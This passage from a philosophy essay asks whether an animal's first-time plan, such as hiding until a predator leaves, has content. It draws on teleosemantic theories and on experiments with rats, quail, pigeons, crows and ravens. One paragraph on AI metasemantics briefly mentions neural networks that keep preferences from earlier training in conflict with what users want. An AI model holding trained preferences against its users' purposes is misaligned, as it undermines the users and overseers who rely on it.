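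Other critics complain that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters each time a state causes a movement. This complaint is especially pressing for a first-time plan, because there is only one occasion to explain. In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Carrie Figdor reports the criticism and argues that the metaphysics behind Dretske's account of behaviour also applies to mental states. If content can be a triggering cause, as her title suggests, then premise 1 is false, because a triggering cause doesn't need to have shaped anything beforehand.

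Ruth Millikan, another leading defender of teleosemantics, rejects premise 1 for a different reason. In *A Bet With Peacocke* (2021), she argues that a state's content depends on its history, and that having a certain history is not a property that can cause anything. Reasons, as such, are therefore not causes. They explain behaviour by showing how it fits into the normal working of a system. In one of her examples, a washing machine's door is locked because the machine hasn't finished spinning and the design keeps the door locked until it has. Similarly, we could explain the animal's hiding as a step in the normal working of a mechanism that makes and carries out plans. The animal's present plan wouldn't need to have shaped any earlier behaviour.

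Dretske would not have accepted this. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that he thought we should reject any theory on which meaning makes no causal difference. The article argues against this with the example of a man who posts a letter for his wife as he leaves to visit a friend. His visit helps explain why he posted it, but the article holds that only her request and his wish to please her were causes. The example isn't convincing, because she would not have asked if he hadn't been leaving, so his visit was a cause in the ordinary sense.

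The missing test could avoid much of this dispute, because a positive result would be good evidence of a plan even if philosophers still disagreed about whether content itself causes anything.

### Do the parts of the plan have enough history?

Premise 2 is true of the plan as a whole, but the animal has represented predators, food and hiding places many times. One reply to the objection is that these representations can get their content from their own histories, and the plan can then get its content from them.

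The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar defence of David Papineau's theory that a desire is for whichever effect led selection or learning to favour it. Critics have pointed to entirely new desires, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection can't have favoured this desire for its effects, because nobody has had it before. Papineau could reply that concepts get their content from the familiar beliefs and desires that contain them, and that people then combine these concepts in new ways. The animal's plan might get its content from the concepts of hiding, predators and food in the same way.

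But it isn't clear that history gives even these parts a definite content. Lockery and Stich discuss birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul, and then also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. Dretske's theory seems to imply that a bird's state represents only foul-tasting monarchs, because only they punished the bird. By the same reasoning, a rat that got food on only some flashes of a light would represent only those flashes, even though it can't tell them from the others and presses the lever for all of them. Lockery and Stich think any sensible theory should say that the rat represents the light.

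The same problem affects the part of the plan that determines when to come out. Suppose every predator that has gone out of the animal's sight has also left the area. The animal might be waiting for the predator to leave, or only for it to disappear from view. If a predator now steps behind a bush and the animal comes out, the animal has made a mistake only if it was waiting for the predator to leave. On Millikan's theory, the relevant content is the condition that has normally allowed the animal's response to succeed, which here is that the predator has left. Karen Neander's theory of perception gives more weight to what the senses evolved to respond to, so the animal's perceptual state would represent something closer to the predator's disappearance from view.

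Even if the parts of a new plan have definite contents, those contents may not explain new behavior on Dretske's account. Ludwig points out that what a belief makes someone do depends on their other beliefs and desires. A person who thinks you have insulted them might hit you, plot against you or do nothing. But on Dretske's account, learning recruits a state to cause a particular kind of movement, and the state's content explains only that kind of movement. The animal's food state was recruited to cause approach. If the same state now helps keep the animal in its refuge, its history of causing approach doesn't explain why.

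Dretske could answer that learning recruits a state for a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on what else the animal represents and wants. Ludwig doubts that reward could do this, because rewards affect an animal through stimuli at its body, and he finds it puzzling how they could fit a state's role to the distant things it represents. But for reward to recruit C in the rat, it was enough that the rat got food when C controlled its pressing. Reward could likewise favour a mechanism that used information about food and predators together, so Ludwig's objection counts only against recruiting states for one movement at a time.

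The complaint about long sequences is closely related. *Content, intention, and explanation* distinguishes two ways the steps of a sequence can fit together. One is chaining, in which the animal's internal organisation fits the structure of its surroundings, so each step can lead to the situation that triggers the next. Dretske's account can explain waiting that works this way, where the sight of unguarded food simply triggers the approach.

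But chaining can't always explain steps that make sense only if the agent is going to reach its goal. One example is the animal that turns down a safe meal because it has learned that predators usually leave quickly. Its reward history favours eating safe food, and refusing the meal doesn't bring the guarded food closer. The refusal makes sense only because the animal expects a better meal later. Dretske would need to explain how the expected meal controls the earlier step, and the separate histories of hiding and approaching don't explain that.

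The reply about parts has a similar gap. The rats in Jeong and Choi's robot experiment learned to drink first and retreat afterwards. A plan to retreat first and drink afterwards would have the same parts, and so would two unrelated intentions to retreat now and drink later. The reward histories of the parts can't determine which of these an animal has. Something must also give meaning to the way the parts are combined, including the idea that one action is a means to another.

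### How a representation can be new and still follow an old rule

Millikan fills this gap by arguing that the rule of combination has a history. She starts from the fact that something can be new under one description and old under another. For example, one identical twin might play the violin and have callouses on the fingertips of the left hand, while the other plays the clarinet and has one on the right thumb. The callouses are in different places, but each protects the tissue under it, as callouses always have.

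Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate the same idea with a chameleon. It may turn a shade of yellow that no ancestor turned, but even so, the colour has the function of hiding it against a background of that shade. Millikan calls this a derived function, because the colour gets its function from the mechanism that produced it.

Representations can have derived functions too. When a honey bee has found nectar, it performs a dance whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. Suppose, for simplicity, that each second of the dance stands for one kilometre. A dance of 2.37 seconds in a particular direction may never have occurred before, but it still represents nectar 2.37 kilometres away in the corresponding direction. Bees found nectar when their dances followed the rule that relates dances to places, so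 selection favoured that rule and didn't have to favour each dance separately.

The same could be true of plans. Suppose the animal has a mechanism that combines actions with their expected results, and that it or its ancestors often succeeded by following the plans this mechanism produced, such as routes around obstacles. If those plans worked because the actions led to the results the plans represented, then the rule that gave them content also covers the new plan, which represents hiding until the predator leaves as a way to get the food. Millikan's theory can therefore give content to the whole plan, not just to its parts.

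So premise 2 doesn't show that the new plan lacks content. The plan hasn't shaped any behaviour, but the rule that gives it meaning may have shaped a great deal. Given this, and Millikan's view that reasons explain by showing how a system normally works, the plan can also explain why the animal hides. She describes practical thinking as "tinkering with these models until solutions are found", where the models represent the surroundings, the agent's goals and the changes the agent can make.

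The rule also determines what the plan represents when it succeeds by luck. Millikan notes that bees can follow a mistaken dance and still find nectar because the wind blows them off course. Their success doesn't make the dance correct. Similarly, suppose the animal plans to hide until the predator leaves, but the predator dies beside the food. The animal can still eat, but not in the way its plan represented.

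On Millikan's theory, the mechanism that produces the representations must have had a systematic way of making them match the world, at least in some circumstances, and whatever used them must have succeeded because they matched. If the waiting animal has such a mechanism, its plan can be new and still have content, but the theory doesn't show that the animal has one.

The theory has an odd consequence for the first animal that planned. If a planning mechanism appeared by mutation, it would have no past successes, so its first plans would seem to represent nothing as wholes, even if they worked perfectly. An animal that built such a mechanism through learning might face the same problem, unless it had inherited a learning process whose function was to build one. The novelty objection therefore still has some force against a new mechanism's first plans, though less against later ones.

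### Can learning supply the missing content?

Garson and Papineau start from a different kind of novelty. Natural selection can explain how owls represent voles, but it has had no time to give people a representation of traffic lights. They answer that learning is itself a process of selection and can create new functions, and therefore new contents, within a lifetime.

They imagine a rat that encounters edible red things and inedible blue things. Red things activate one neuron and blue things another, and both neurons connect to a third that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but not when it tries a blue one, so its brain keeps the connection from the first neuron and eliminates the other. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding when edible things are present, and its activity represents something edible, or something red on Neander's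 theory. Research on dopamine makes this plausible, since dopamine appears to signal unexpected rewards and may selectively strengthen the connections that helped produce them.

One objection is that connections in the brain only persist, whereas organisms reproduce. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury argued that if persistence were enough for a function, the hardness of rocks on a beach would seem to have one, because hard rocks last longer than soft ones. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't compete, since how fast one wears away doesn't affect the others. Connections in the brain do compete, so the survival of one can depend on the elimination of another. This seems a good reason to treat them differently from rocks.

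A harder question for Garson and Papineau is whether they need to say that learning creates functions. Animals evolved the ability to learn from reward, so perhaps everything they learn has a derived function, like the chameleon's colour. Garson and Papineau point to addictive drugs, which can release dopamine without any biological benefit and so strengthen the behaviour that obtained them. It seems natural to say that this behaviour has the function of getting the drug, although the learning mechanism didn't evolve for that. If they are right, a learner's own history can determine the function of its behaviour even when that function conflicts with what natural selection favoured.

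Selection by reward doesn't give content to a first-time plan. A connection acquires its new function only after it has produced a reward. Reward can therefore give content to the animal's representations of food and danger, but it can't have selected a plan the animal hasn't yet acted on, such as a plan to wait.

Garson and Papineau's treatment of classical conditioning is more helpful. Conditioning connects the neurons that respond to a bell with those that respond to food, and they argue that this connection represents that food will follow the bell. Reward doesn't have to select the connection, because evolution gave animals a mechanism for forming connections that match the regularities around them. Each connection has a function derived from that mechanism as soon as it forms.

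An animal that had watched predators come and go could therefore represent that a predator will leave before this information had helped it get food. Dretske's theory has more difficulty explaining this, since on that theory a state has content only when learning recruits it to control a movement. But the plan also requires the animal to represent that the food will remain and that hiding will keep it safe in the meantime.

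Garson and Papineau, following Millikan, suggest that a process like selection could also produce new concepts without testing them by reward. Suppose a person has one concept for both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. After tasting both, the person judges that the stuff is sweet and also that it isn't. The contradiction gives them a reason to drop the concept or divide it in two. An animal capable of something similar might form separate concepts for predators that soon leave and predators that stay. These concepts would be more useful for planning, but the animal would still have to combine them into a plan.

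In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) also counts learning from feedback among the processes that can fix functions, along with natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea normally requires one of these processes to have stabilised an outcome that the system produces in response to different inputs and under different conditions. Something inside the system must also have a relation to the world that helps the system produce that outcome. For instance, a state might correlate with the presence of a predator, or the relations among several states might match the relations among places, as in a map.

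Correlations give content to parts of a plan, such as the animal's predator state. A map could do more, because an animal can use it to find a route it has never taken. If past success depended on the match between the map and the surroundings, it is reasonable to think that a new route on the map has content as a whole. An internal structure that represented which events lead to which could do the same for a plan that links hiding, the predator's departure and eating. Shea's theory might therefore explain how a whole plan has content, if the animal uses a structure that connects the plan's steps. But Shea sets aside beliefs and desires to concentrate on simpler representations, so the theory alone does not show that the animal intends to carry out the plan.

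### Training history or human purposes?

Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein have recently applied these theories to artificial systems, arguing that training can give a network's internal states functions much as selection or learning does in animals. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that these functions should come from what designers, deployers and users want the system to do. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only taught it to predict the next word. The function of a part of the system is to do whatever helps the system serve this purpose.

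Hurshman objected that engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend those parts to have particular functions. The 2026 paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because of mineral structures that the Romans knew nothing about. The paper argues that the minerals still had the function of forming these structures, because this helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. It also argues that researchers who study a network's internal states usually want to know how those states contribute to the network's present use, not what they did in training.

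If this is right, a network's plan to wait out a simulated predator could have content the first time it occurs, as long as the plan helps the network do what its users want. But the proposal seems less suited to explaining behaviour that conflicts with what users want. For example, it would be hard to explain the preferences that Brown and Young's networks kept from earlier training without mentioning that training. The proposal also can't explain how the waiting animal's plan has content, because the animal has no designer or user to give its plan a purpose.

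## How much new behaviour can conditioning produce by itself?

A new plan can have content if the animal has a mechanism that combines what it has learned about actions and their results. Ordinary conditioning might be such a mechanism. Papineau explored this possibility while looking for a kind of means-ends reasoning that people have and other animals lack. He proposed a series of limits on what animals can do, but found animals that exceeded each one. He calls the search a failure, but it is a useful guide to what conditioning can do.

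### Apples and predators

Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when they threaten it. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. Shaking a tree would bring some down, but only hunger makes this animal shake trees, so it doesn't shake one.

Papineau thinks that even this animal represents facts about causes. If it shakes trees when hungry because shaking has brought food to it or its ancestors, its disposition to shake embodies the information that shaking produces apples. One might object that a disposition is only know-how, not something an animal can reason with. Papineau replies that every disposition has a physical basis in the animal, and this basis combines with hunger and the sight of a tree to produce the action, much as a belief combines with a desire. But the primate can't put its two pieces of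 information together, because each affects its behaviour only when the right drive is active.

Natural selection could give the primate a further disposition to shake trees when threatened, but only if an ancestor had already done this and benefited. Reward could also produce the disposition, but only if the primate itself had already done this and benefited. Papineau initially hypothesised that all nonhuman animals have this limitation, which would make novel behaviour impossible for them.

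Classical conditioning refutes the hypothesis that animals act in a given way in a given circumstance only if doing so has previously benefited them or their ancestors. A hungry dog that has often heard a bell just before food arrived will go to the feeding place when it hears the bell alone. It will do this even if neither it nor its ancestors have gained anything by approaching at the sound of a bell. Papineau describes this as a simple inference: food follows the bell, and approaching food leads to eating, so approaching at the bell leads to eating. Because classical conditioning is widespread, almost all animals can carry an old action over to a new circumstance.

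Classical conditioning can also make an animal do the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Once the signal no longer predicted food, the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. An animal that waits out a predator also has to hold back from food in order to get it, but when the pigeon held back, the food that followed made it start pecking again.

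The dog and the pigeon were using an old action for an old purpose. Papineau therefore tried a narrower claim, that animals are incapable only of strongly novel behaviour.

### Rats that became thirsty

An experiment from the late 1980s shows that rats can go beyond this limit too. Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned dry food pellets and the other earned sugar water. Both rewards relieved hunger, and the rats were not thirsty, so they had no special reason to prefer the sugar water.

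Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty and measured how much they pressed the lever when it no longer brought any reward, so the rats could not learn during the test which action was better for thirst. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), summarising the result in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, report that rats that had already had a chance to consume both rewards while thirsty pressed more if the lever had brought the solution than if it had brought pellets. For rats without that experience, it made no difference which reward the lever had brought.

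The rats had this experience with no lever or chain present, and it worked whether it came before or after the training. Drinking only the solution while thirsty was enough, but drinking water was not, so the rats needed to learn something about the solution. To relieve their thirst, the rats that had learned this used an action that had never relieved it before, which makes their behaviour strongly novel.

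Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect when they made rats less thirsty. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink, gave half of them free access to water, and then tested them all without rewards. Among the rats that were no longer thirsty, those that had only ever tasted the drink while thirsty pressed 107 per cent as often as in their last training session, while those that had also tasted it when they weren't thirsty pressed 40 per cent as often. In another experiment, 36 rats earned one drink with a lever and another with a chain. When they were less thirsty, they cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted when they weren't thirsty. A general association between the training box and drinking would have affected both actions equally.

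Heyes and Dickinson use the thirst experiment to warn against concluding too quickly that an animal isn't acting for the sake of a result. Thirst may have had no effect on the inexperienced rats only because they didn't know that the solution relieves it. An animal that fails to wait out a predator may also lack a relevant fact.

### Stored facts or linked dispositions?

Dickinson and Papineau agree that the rats made an inference but disagree about how they made it. According to Papineau, Dickinson thinks the rats stored two facts in a form somewhat like sentences: pulling the chain brings the solution, and the solution relieves thirst. On this view, the rats then concluded that pulling the chain would relieve their thirst.

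Papineau thinks that secondary reinforcement could produce the same behaviour without a stored sentence. On this account, the rats regularly got the solution just before relief from hunger during training, so they came to want it for itself. Pulling the chain satisfied this desire, which disposed them to pull the chain whenever they wanted the solution. After they drank the solution while thirsty, thirst also triggered the desire for it, and that desire made them pull the chain.

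In a footnote, Papineau uses the same idea to explain how the primate could come to shake a tree when threatened. If having apples to hand regularly comes before eating, the animal will come to want apples to hand, and it will shake trees when it has this desire. If the appearance of a predator also makes it want apples to hand, it will shake a tree then too. He adds that natural selection could produce the same result by giving an animal both links, from predator to desire and from desire to shaking, without any ancestor ever having shaken a tree at a predator's approach.

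| Animal | Original need | Acquired desire | Action that has satisfied the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Relief from thirst | Sucrose solution | Pulling the chain |
| Primate | Safety from a predator | Apples to hand | Shaking a tree |
| Animal near guarded food | Food | The predator's departure | Hiding |

This explanation needs more than basic Q-learning, which is model-free. Suppose pellets and solution are each worth 5 to a hungry rat. Q-learning would give pressing and pulling the same estimated value, and drinking the solution somewhere else would change neither estimate, so a thirsty Q-learner would not prefer the chain. Papineau's rats have to keep track of which desire each action satisfied as well as how good the result was.

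Papineau says little about how conditioning connects an action to the right desire. A hungry rat in training wants both the pellets and the solution. If getting the solution strengthened the connection between pulling the chain and every active desire, then wanting pellets would also make the rat pull the chain. So getting the solution must strengthen only the connection between pulling and the desire for the solution. A rat that learns this way has in effect recorded which action leads to which outcome, even if it has nothing like a sentence in its head.

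An experimenter could test the two accounts by using an outcome that the rat doesn't want during training. Suppose that pulling a chain produces a faint smell of lemon and pressing a lever a faint smell of mint, with no reward for either. The experimenter then pairs lemon with food in another cage and finally lets the rat choose between the chain and the lever. A rat that had stored what each action produces should choose the chain. On Papineau's account, the smell satisfied no desire when the rat first pulled the chain, so it would not have strengthened anything. Tolman and Honzik's rats learned much of a maze's layout before they found any food there, which suggests that rats can store this sort of information. But exploring or smelling something new might be rewarding in itself, so the experimenter would need to check that neither smell made the rats press or pull more.

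Later work has also brought the two sides closer together. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associative theories can capture how beliefs and desires guide people's decisions. In some of these theories, thinking of a goal calls to mind the action that has achieved it before. In others, considering a possible action calls to mind its result. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* reports that recent versions of Dickinson's own model include both routes. Papineau's explanation resembles the route from goal to action. The two sides therefore now disagree less about whether rats have associations or sentences than about what rats can use their information for.

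### Would the same links make an animal wait?

To wait out a predator in this way, an animal would have to want the predator to leave and have learned that hiding satisfies this desire. Both are plausible. A predator's departure regularly comes before safety, so the animal could come to want it for its own sake. If predators have often left while the animal was hiding, their departure could also have strengthened hiding, even if hiding didn't cause them to leave, because reinforcement only requires that the reward follow the action.

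However, the desire would have to be quite specific. The animal would have to want the predator to leave while the animal itself stayed where it was. If it merely wanted no predator nearby, it could satisfy that desire by running away, which has worked before.

Nothing links this animal's hunger to a desire for predators to leave, because no food followed when they left in its past encounters. It is in the same position as the rats that had never drunk the solution while thirsty. Linked dispositions alone should not lead it to wait in order to get the food, although it might still hide out of fear.

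An experimenter could supply the missing link. Suppose a hungry animal behind glass repeatedly sees a predator leave and receives food soon afterwards. It has no chance to hide, so it can't learn that hiding leads to food. Comparison animals see as many departures and get as much food, but at unrelated times. Each animal then meets a predator beside food for the first time, and can either hide nearby or leave the area. Papineau's mechanism predicts that only the animals that received food after the departures will hide nearby in order to eat. If the comparison animals did so just as often, and only when there was food to wait for, linked dispositions would not explain it. They could be using a model, since they know that predators leave and that food stays where it is.

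This complicates the most informative of the earlier tests, in which an animal learns elsewhere that a predator never leaves. An animal with linked dispositions could pass, because if it hides repeatedly and the predator stays, hiding no longer satisfies its desire for the predator to leave, and the connection between that desire and hiding weakens. The test can therefore show that the animal isn't hiding only out of fear, but not that it is using a model.

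Changing what happens to the food would be more revealing. Suppose the animal learns, by watching from a safe place, that this kind of predator always eats the food before it leaves. Waiting would then gain the animal nothing and incur a penalty of 1 for each step in hiding, so its value would fall from 2.9 to about −3.6, and a planner should flee. But a desire acquired through secondary reinforcement can outlast its usefulness. Papineau gives the example of an animal that passes a landmark on its way to food and comes to want to pass it for its own sake. This desire fades only after the animal has repeatedly passed the landmark without finding food. An animal that had come to want predators to leave might likewise keep hiding until it had several times found no food after they left.

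### Learning by watching

Papineau next considered whether animals can learn about means and ends by watching. *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (Papineau 2001) had argued that people can discover a new means by observation, whereas other animals learn only from first-hand experience. He illustrates this with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in a campfire, where they burst open, and the monkeys ate them. But the other monkeys didn't start doing this themselves, even after one had somehow learned how.

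It would be hard for a monkey to learn to put coconuts in a fire through conditioning if it had only watched this happen. A monkey that watches a coconut go into the fire may come to expect food, and it may salivate or move closer. But it hasn't put anything in the fire itself, so the food can't strengthen that action.

Papineau makes the same point about imagination, which many people think lets us find new means by picturing an action and its result. He argues that if picturing something is like faintly seeing it, it should influence action no more than seeing it does. This is persuasive for an animal that imagines someone else's success, but less so for one that starts with an action it could take itself and works out what would follow.

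In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes describe a 1998 experiment in which Akins and Zentall let Japanese quail watch a trained bird work a lever with either its beak or its feet. Half of the observers saw the trained bird get food for this, and half saw it get nothing. The observers that saw it get food tended to copy its method. The others pecked and stepped in the same proportions whichever method they had seen.

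These results contradict Papineau's claim that only people can learn from observation in this way, and he offered no new limit. The rats had already shown that an animal can put an old action to a new use, and the quail showed that the animal doesn't need first-hand experience of the link between action and reward.

A later experiment by Dorrance and Zentall suggests how the quail might do this. Observers copied only if they were hungry while they watched, not if they became hungry later. This would be strange if they had simply stored the fact that pecking brings food. Papineau suggests that a hungry quail shares some of the other bird's satisfaction, which rewards its own tendency to copy. But hungry birds may just pay more attention to food. Heyes suggested to him that, because quail often eat together, the sight of another bird eating could have become a secondary reinforcer. Seeing the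 trained bird eat would then strengthen the observer's urge to copy, without the observer learning what the action achieves.

Papineau and Heyes proposed testing this with outcome devaluation. Observer birds would see pecking bring one kind of food and stepping another, then eat their fill of one food. A bird with only a strengthened urge to peck should peck just as much whichever food it had eaten. In *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons*, Saggerson, George and Honey (2005) used a similar method and found that pigeons were sensitive to the outcomes they had watched. But in *Blind imitation in pigeons (Columba livia)*, McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues (2006) found that pigeons copied another bird just as much when it was rarely rewarded as when it got food every time. Pigeons can evidently learn from the results other birds get, but they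 also copy regardless of results.

An animal could therefore learn to wait out a predator by watching another animal wait and then eat. The first time it waited, it would never have been rewarded for waiting, but it might not be planning either, so a test for planning needs animals that have never seen others wait.

### Is there a line between association and reason?

Papineau and Heyes argue that a bird could pass the food test through association alone, without reasoning. The bird might have associated pecking with red food, and eating its fill of red food might then suppress pecking through the same association. This is still associative learning, though it involves more than a simple link from a situation to an action.

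They think contrasting reason with association does more harm than good, and would rather ask which mechanism an animal has and which conclusions that mechanism lets it draw. Conditioned animals have information about what their actions lead to, so having representations doesn't separate reason from association. Defining a rational animal as one that can draw any conclusion from what it knows doesn't help either, because no animal can do this, and even if one could, its unlimited ability wouldn't explain how it worked.

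Heyes and Dickinson have a different worry, that people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even when a sunflower turns towards the light. Researchers therefore need a way to tell when such explanations are wrong. Heyes and Dickinson hold that an animal's action should be explained this way only if there is experimental evidence that it came from a desire for a result and a belief that the action would bring it about.

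These positions are compatible. Experiments can reveal what an animal does with its information, whether or not we call the process reasoning. For example, an animal might learn by classical conditioning that a predator that appears will usually leave. If the animal only learns to respond to the predator's presence as it already responds to the predator's departure, it may come out of hiding too early. To wait sensibly, the animal has to use what it has learned to decide whether to stay in hiding.

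### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Apparent flashes of insight are a harder test for conditioning. In 1917, Wolfgang Köhler reported that chimpanzees sometimes paused over a problem and then suddenly solved it, for example by moving a box under a banana they couldn't reach. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave pigeons a small version of this problem. In separate training, the birds had learned to push a box towards a green spot on the floor, and to climb onto a box under a toy banana and peck the banana. They had also learned that jumping and flying at the banana brought no reward.

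In the test, there was no green spot, the banana hung out of reach, and the box stood away from it. *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It* (Epstein, 1985) reports that each bird looked confused at first. The bird stretched towards the banana, turned to the box and went round in circles. Then it suddenly pushed the box towards the banana, stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked.

Epstein explains this without appealing to insight. The scene resembled both training situations, so the bird switched between what it had learned to do in each. Reaching for the banana failed, as it had before, and the bird turned more and more to the box. With only the box in front of it, it began to push. Pushing brought the box closer to the banana until the bird saw the familiar sight of a box under a banana, which made it climb and peck. Epstein calls this last process automatic chaining. Some birds climbed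 too early, got down, pushed the box further and climbed again.

Performance depended heavily on training, and birds with gaps in their training performed worse in ways that reflected what they had missed. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a bird that had separately learned to peck a banana, climb onto a box, open a door and push a box towards targets. When the box was behind the door and the banana was out of reach, the bird quickly combined all four behaviours.

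This explanation is weakest on why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. They had learned to push it towards a green spot, which looked nothing like a banana. Epstein suggests, based on other experiments, that the banana had become important to the birds because pecking it had brought food. But a bird that pushes a box towards whatever matters to it has a skill that it can use for different goals, and simple chaining doesn't explain that. However, Cook and Fowler (2014) tested pigeons on a task modelled on Epstein's and reported an absence of means-end processing. This counts against treating the original performance as a plan, but it also raises the question of how reliably pigeons push the box in the right direction.

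Epstein also turned his explanation into equations for how the probability of each action changes over time. For automatic chaining, the equation is

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (1 − yₙ)λy′ₙ

where yₙ is the present probability of one action, y′ₙ is that of another action that encourages it, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly it does so. The equation applies only while the other action is becoming more likely. If climbing has a probability of 0.2, pushing has one of 0.5 and λ is 0.4, then the probability of climbing rises to 0.36. Other equations make actions less likely when they fail, or bring back older actions that once worked.

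Epstein applied these equations to 30 students who had to tie together two strings that hung 4.8 metres apart, too far for anyone to hold both at once. The solution was to tie an object to one string and swing it. All 15 students with a short, heavy object succeeded, in an average of 2.75 minutes. Only 11 of the 15 with a long object succeeded within 15 minutes, and several of the 15 wasted time trying to reach the other string with it. The equations produced a rise and fall of actions similar to the students', although Epstein had estimated the values of λ.

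The equations described the students' behaviour reasonably well, even though people can plan and some of the students may have done so. This weakens the case against planning in pigeons, because an associative model could fit a pigeon's behaviour even if the pigeon had a plan.

Chaining could also produce waiting for a predator to leave, if the sight of unguarded food triggered the animal's approach. But the pigeon's pushing steadily created the situation it needed, whereas hiding doesn't make the predator leave. Until it leaves, nothing in the scene rewards waiting, so fear would have to keep the animal in hiding.

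### Crows that build tools

New Caledonian crows have solved a problem with less relevant training. Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, gave eight crows a box containing food that they could push out with a long stick. The researchers then replaced the sticks with pieces that were too short but could fit together. Without training or a demonstration, four crows joined two pieces and used the longer tool to get the food. One later made tools from three and four pieces.

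These crows had never received food for joining pieces, so reward for that action can't explain the first success. They also built tools when the food was too far away to reach with a single piece, not whenever they had pieces to play with. This is what one would expect if they were building the tools for a purpose.

However, these birds use tools in the wild and readily poke sticks into holes. A crow that pushed one piece into another by chance would then be holding a tool like the long stick that had already worked. Secondary reinforcement could make a long stick attractive, and after one success the crow could learn to build another. The best evidence of a plan would therefore be a crow that joined two pieces without ever having fitted any together by accident, and carried the result straight to the box. The same species failed Taylor's test of acting on a cause it had only watched, so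 its skill with tools may not extend to other kinds of problem.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

Other experiments seem to show animals preparing for the future. In a study by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room, and when it was allowed back an hour later, or 14 hours later in one condition, it could use the tool if it had chosen it. Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar study with ravens, which learned to drop a stone into an apparatus or to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals had planned.

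Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that can't imagine the future. Lind had developed it with colleagues in Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. The model keeps one estimate, v, of how good each action is in each situation, and another, w, of how good the situation is in itself. If action B leads from situation S to situation S′, it updates them as follows:

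v(S,B) ← v(S,B) + α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S,B)]

w(S) ← w(S) + α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the value of food, and α is the step size, as in Q-learning. The values w represent secondary reinforcement.

Suppose a raven picks up a stone, comes to the apparatus and uses the stone to get food worth 6. Lind set α at 0.2 and started every v at 1. For simplicity, this example starts every w at 0 and ignores the small cost of acting. On the first trial, using the stone leads to food, so its v rises from 1 to 2. Picking up the stone leads only to the apparatus, which has no value yet, so its v falls to 0.8. But the first trial also raises the apparatus's w to 1.2, so on the second trial the v of picking up the stone rises to 0.88. It reaches about 3.1 after eight trials and almost 6 after 35.

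The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the action's value, so it chooses higher-valued actions more often. If the raven has handled each of three useless objects five times without reward, picking one up is worth about 0.33. After eight training trials with the stone, the model would choose the stone about 85 per cent of the time. Without secondary reinforcement, the value of picking up the stone would fall to about 0.17, and the model would choose it only 22 per cent of the time, slightly less than chance. The model can also choose a tool more often than an immediate small treat worth 2, because the tool has become worth more.

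Lind's full simulations, with 500 animals, reproduced the main patterns in both studies and explained why the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had at least 35 training trials with the bottle caps and also learned that the other objects were useless, whereas the apes had as few as five trials with one of their tools and were not taught that the other objects were useless. Both species could also earn rewards with the right tool between tests, so they kept learning during the studies.

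The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, which Lind suggests may be due to the real birds' long experience with objects and people. In another experiment, apes received a reward for bringing back the right tool, though they no longer had to use it. They brought it back only 2 times in 16, less often than the model predicted. Mulcahy and Call took this as a sign that the apes had planned in the earlier experiments, and had not just learned to carry a tool. Lind replies that the delay made it hard to connect the tool with the reward, and that a larger penalty for acting would bring the model's prediction closer to the result. Both replies are reasonable, but adjusting a model after the fact makes its success less impressive.

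The model also has limits. It doesn't represent hunger or thirst, so it can't explain why thirsty rats pulled the chain, although Lind thinks such states would be easy to add. It doesn't cover experiments on food-storing jays, whose behaviour Lind attributes to specialised inherited abilities. Papineau and Heyes also admit that they see no equally obvious associative explanation for some of the achievements of scrub jays. *Sequences and animal intelligence* points out another difficulty, which is that the effort of learning a sequence can grow exponentially with its length. An animal with five possible actions at each step has 25 two-step sequences to try, but 3,125 five-step ones.

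Waiting out a predator is a short sequence, and Lind notes that animals can learn waiting like any other behaviour if rewards eventually follow it. Young predators, for instance, learn to stalk. An animal that had often waited for a larger member of its group to leave a fruit tree might also wait for a predator to leave, because the situations are alike. But an animal that had never eaten after waiting would have no learned value for waiting to carry over.

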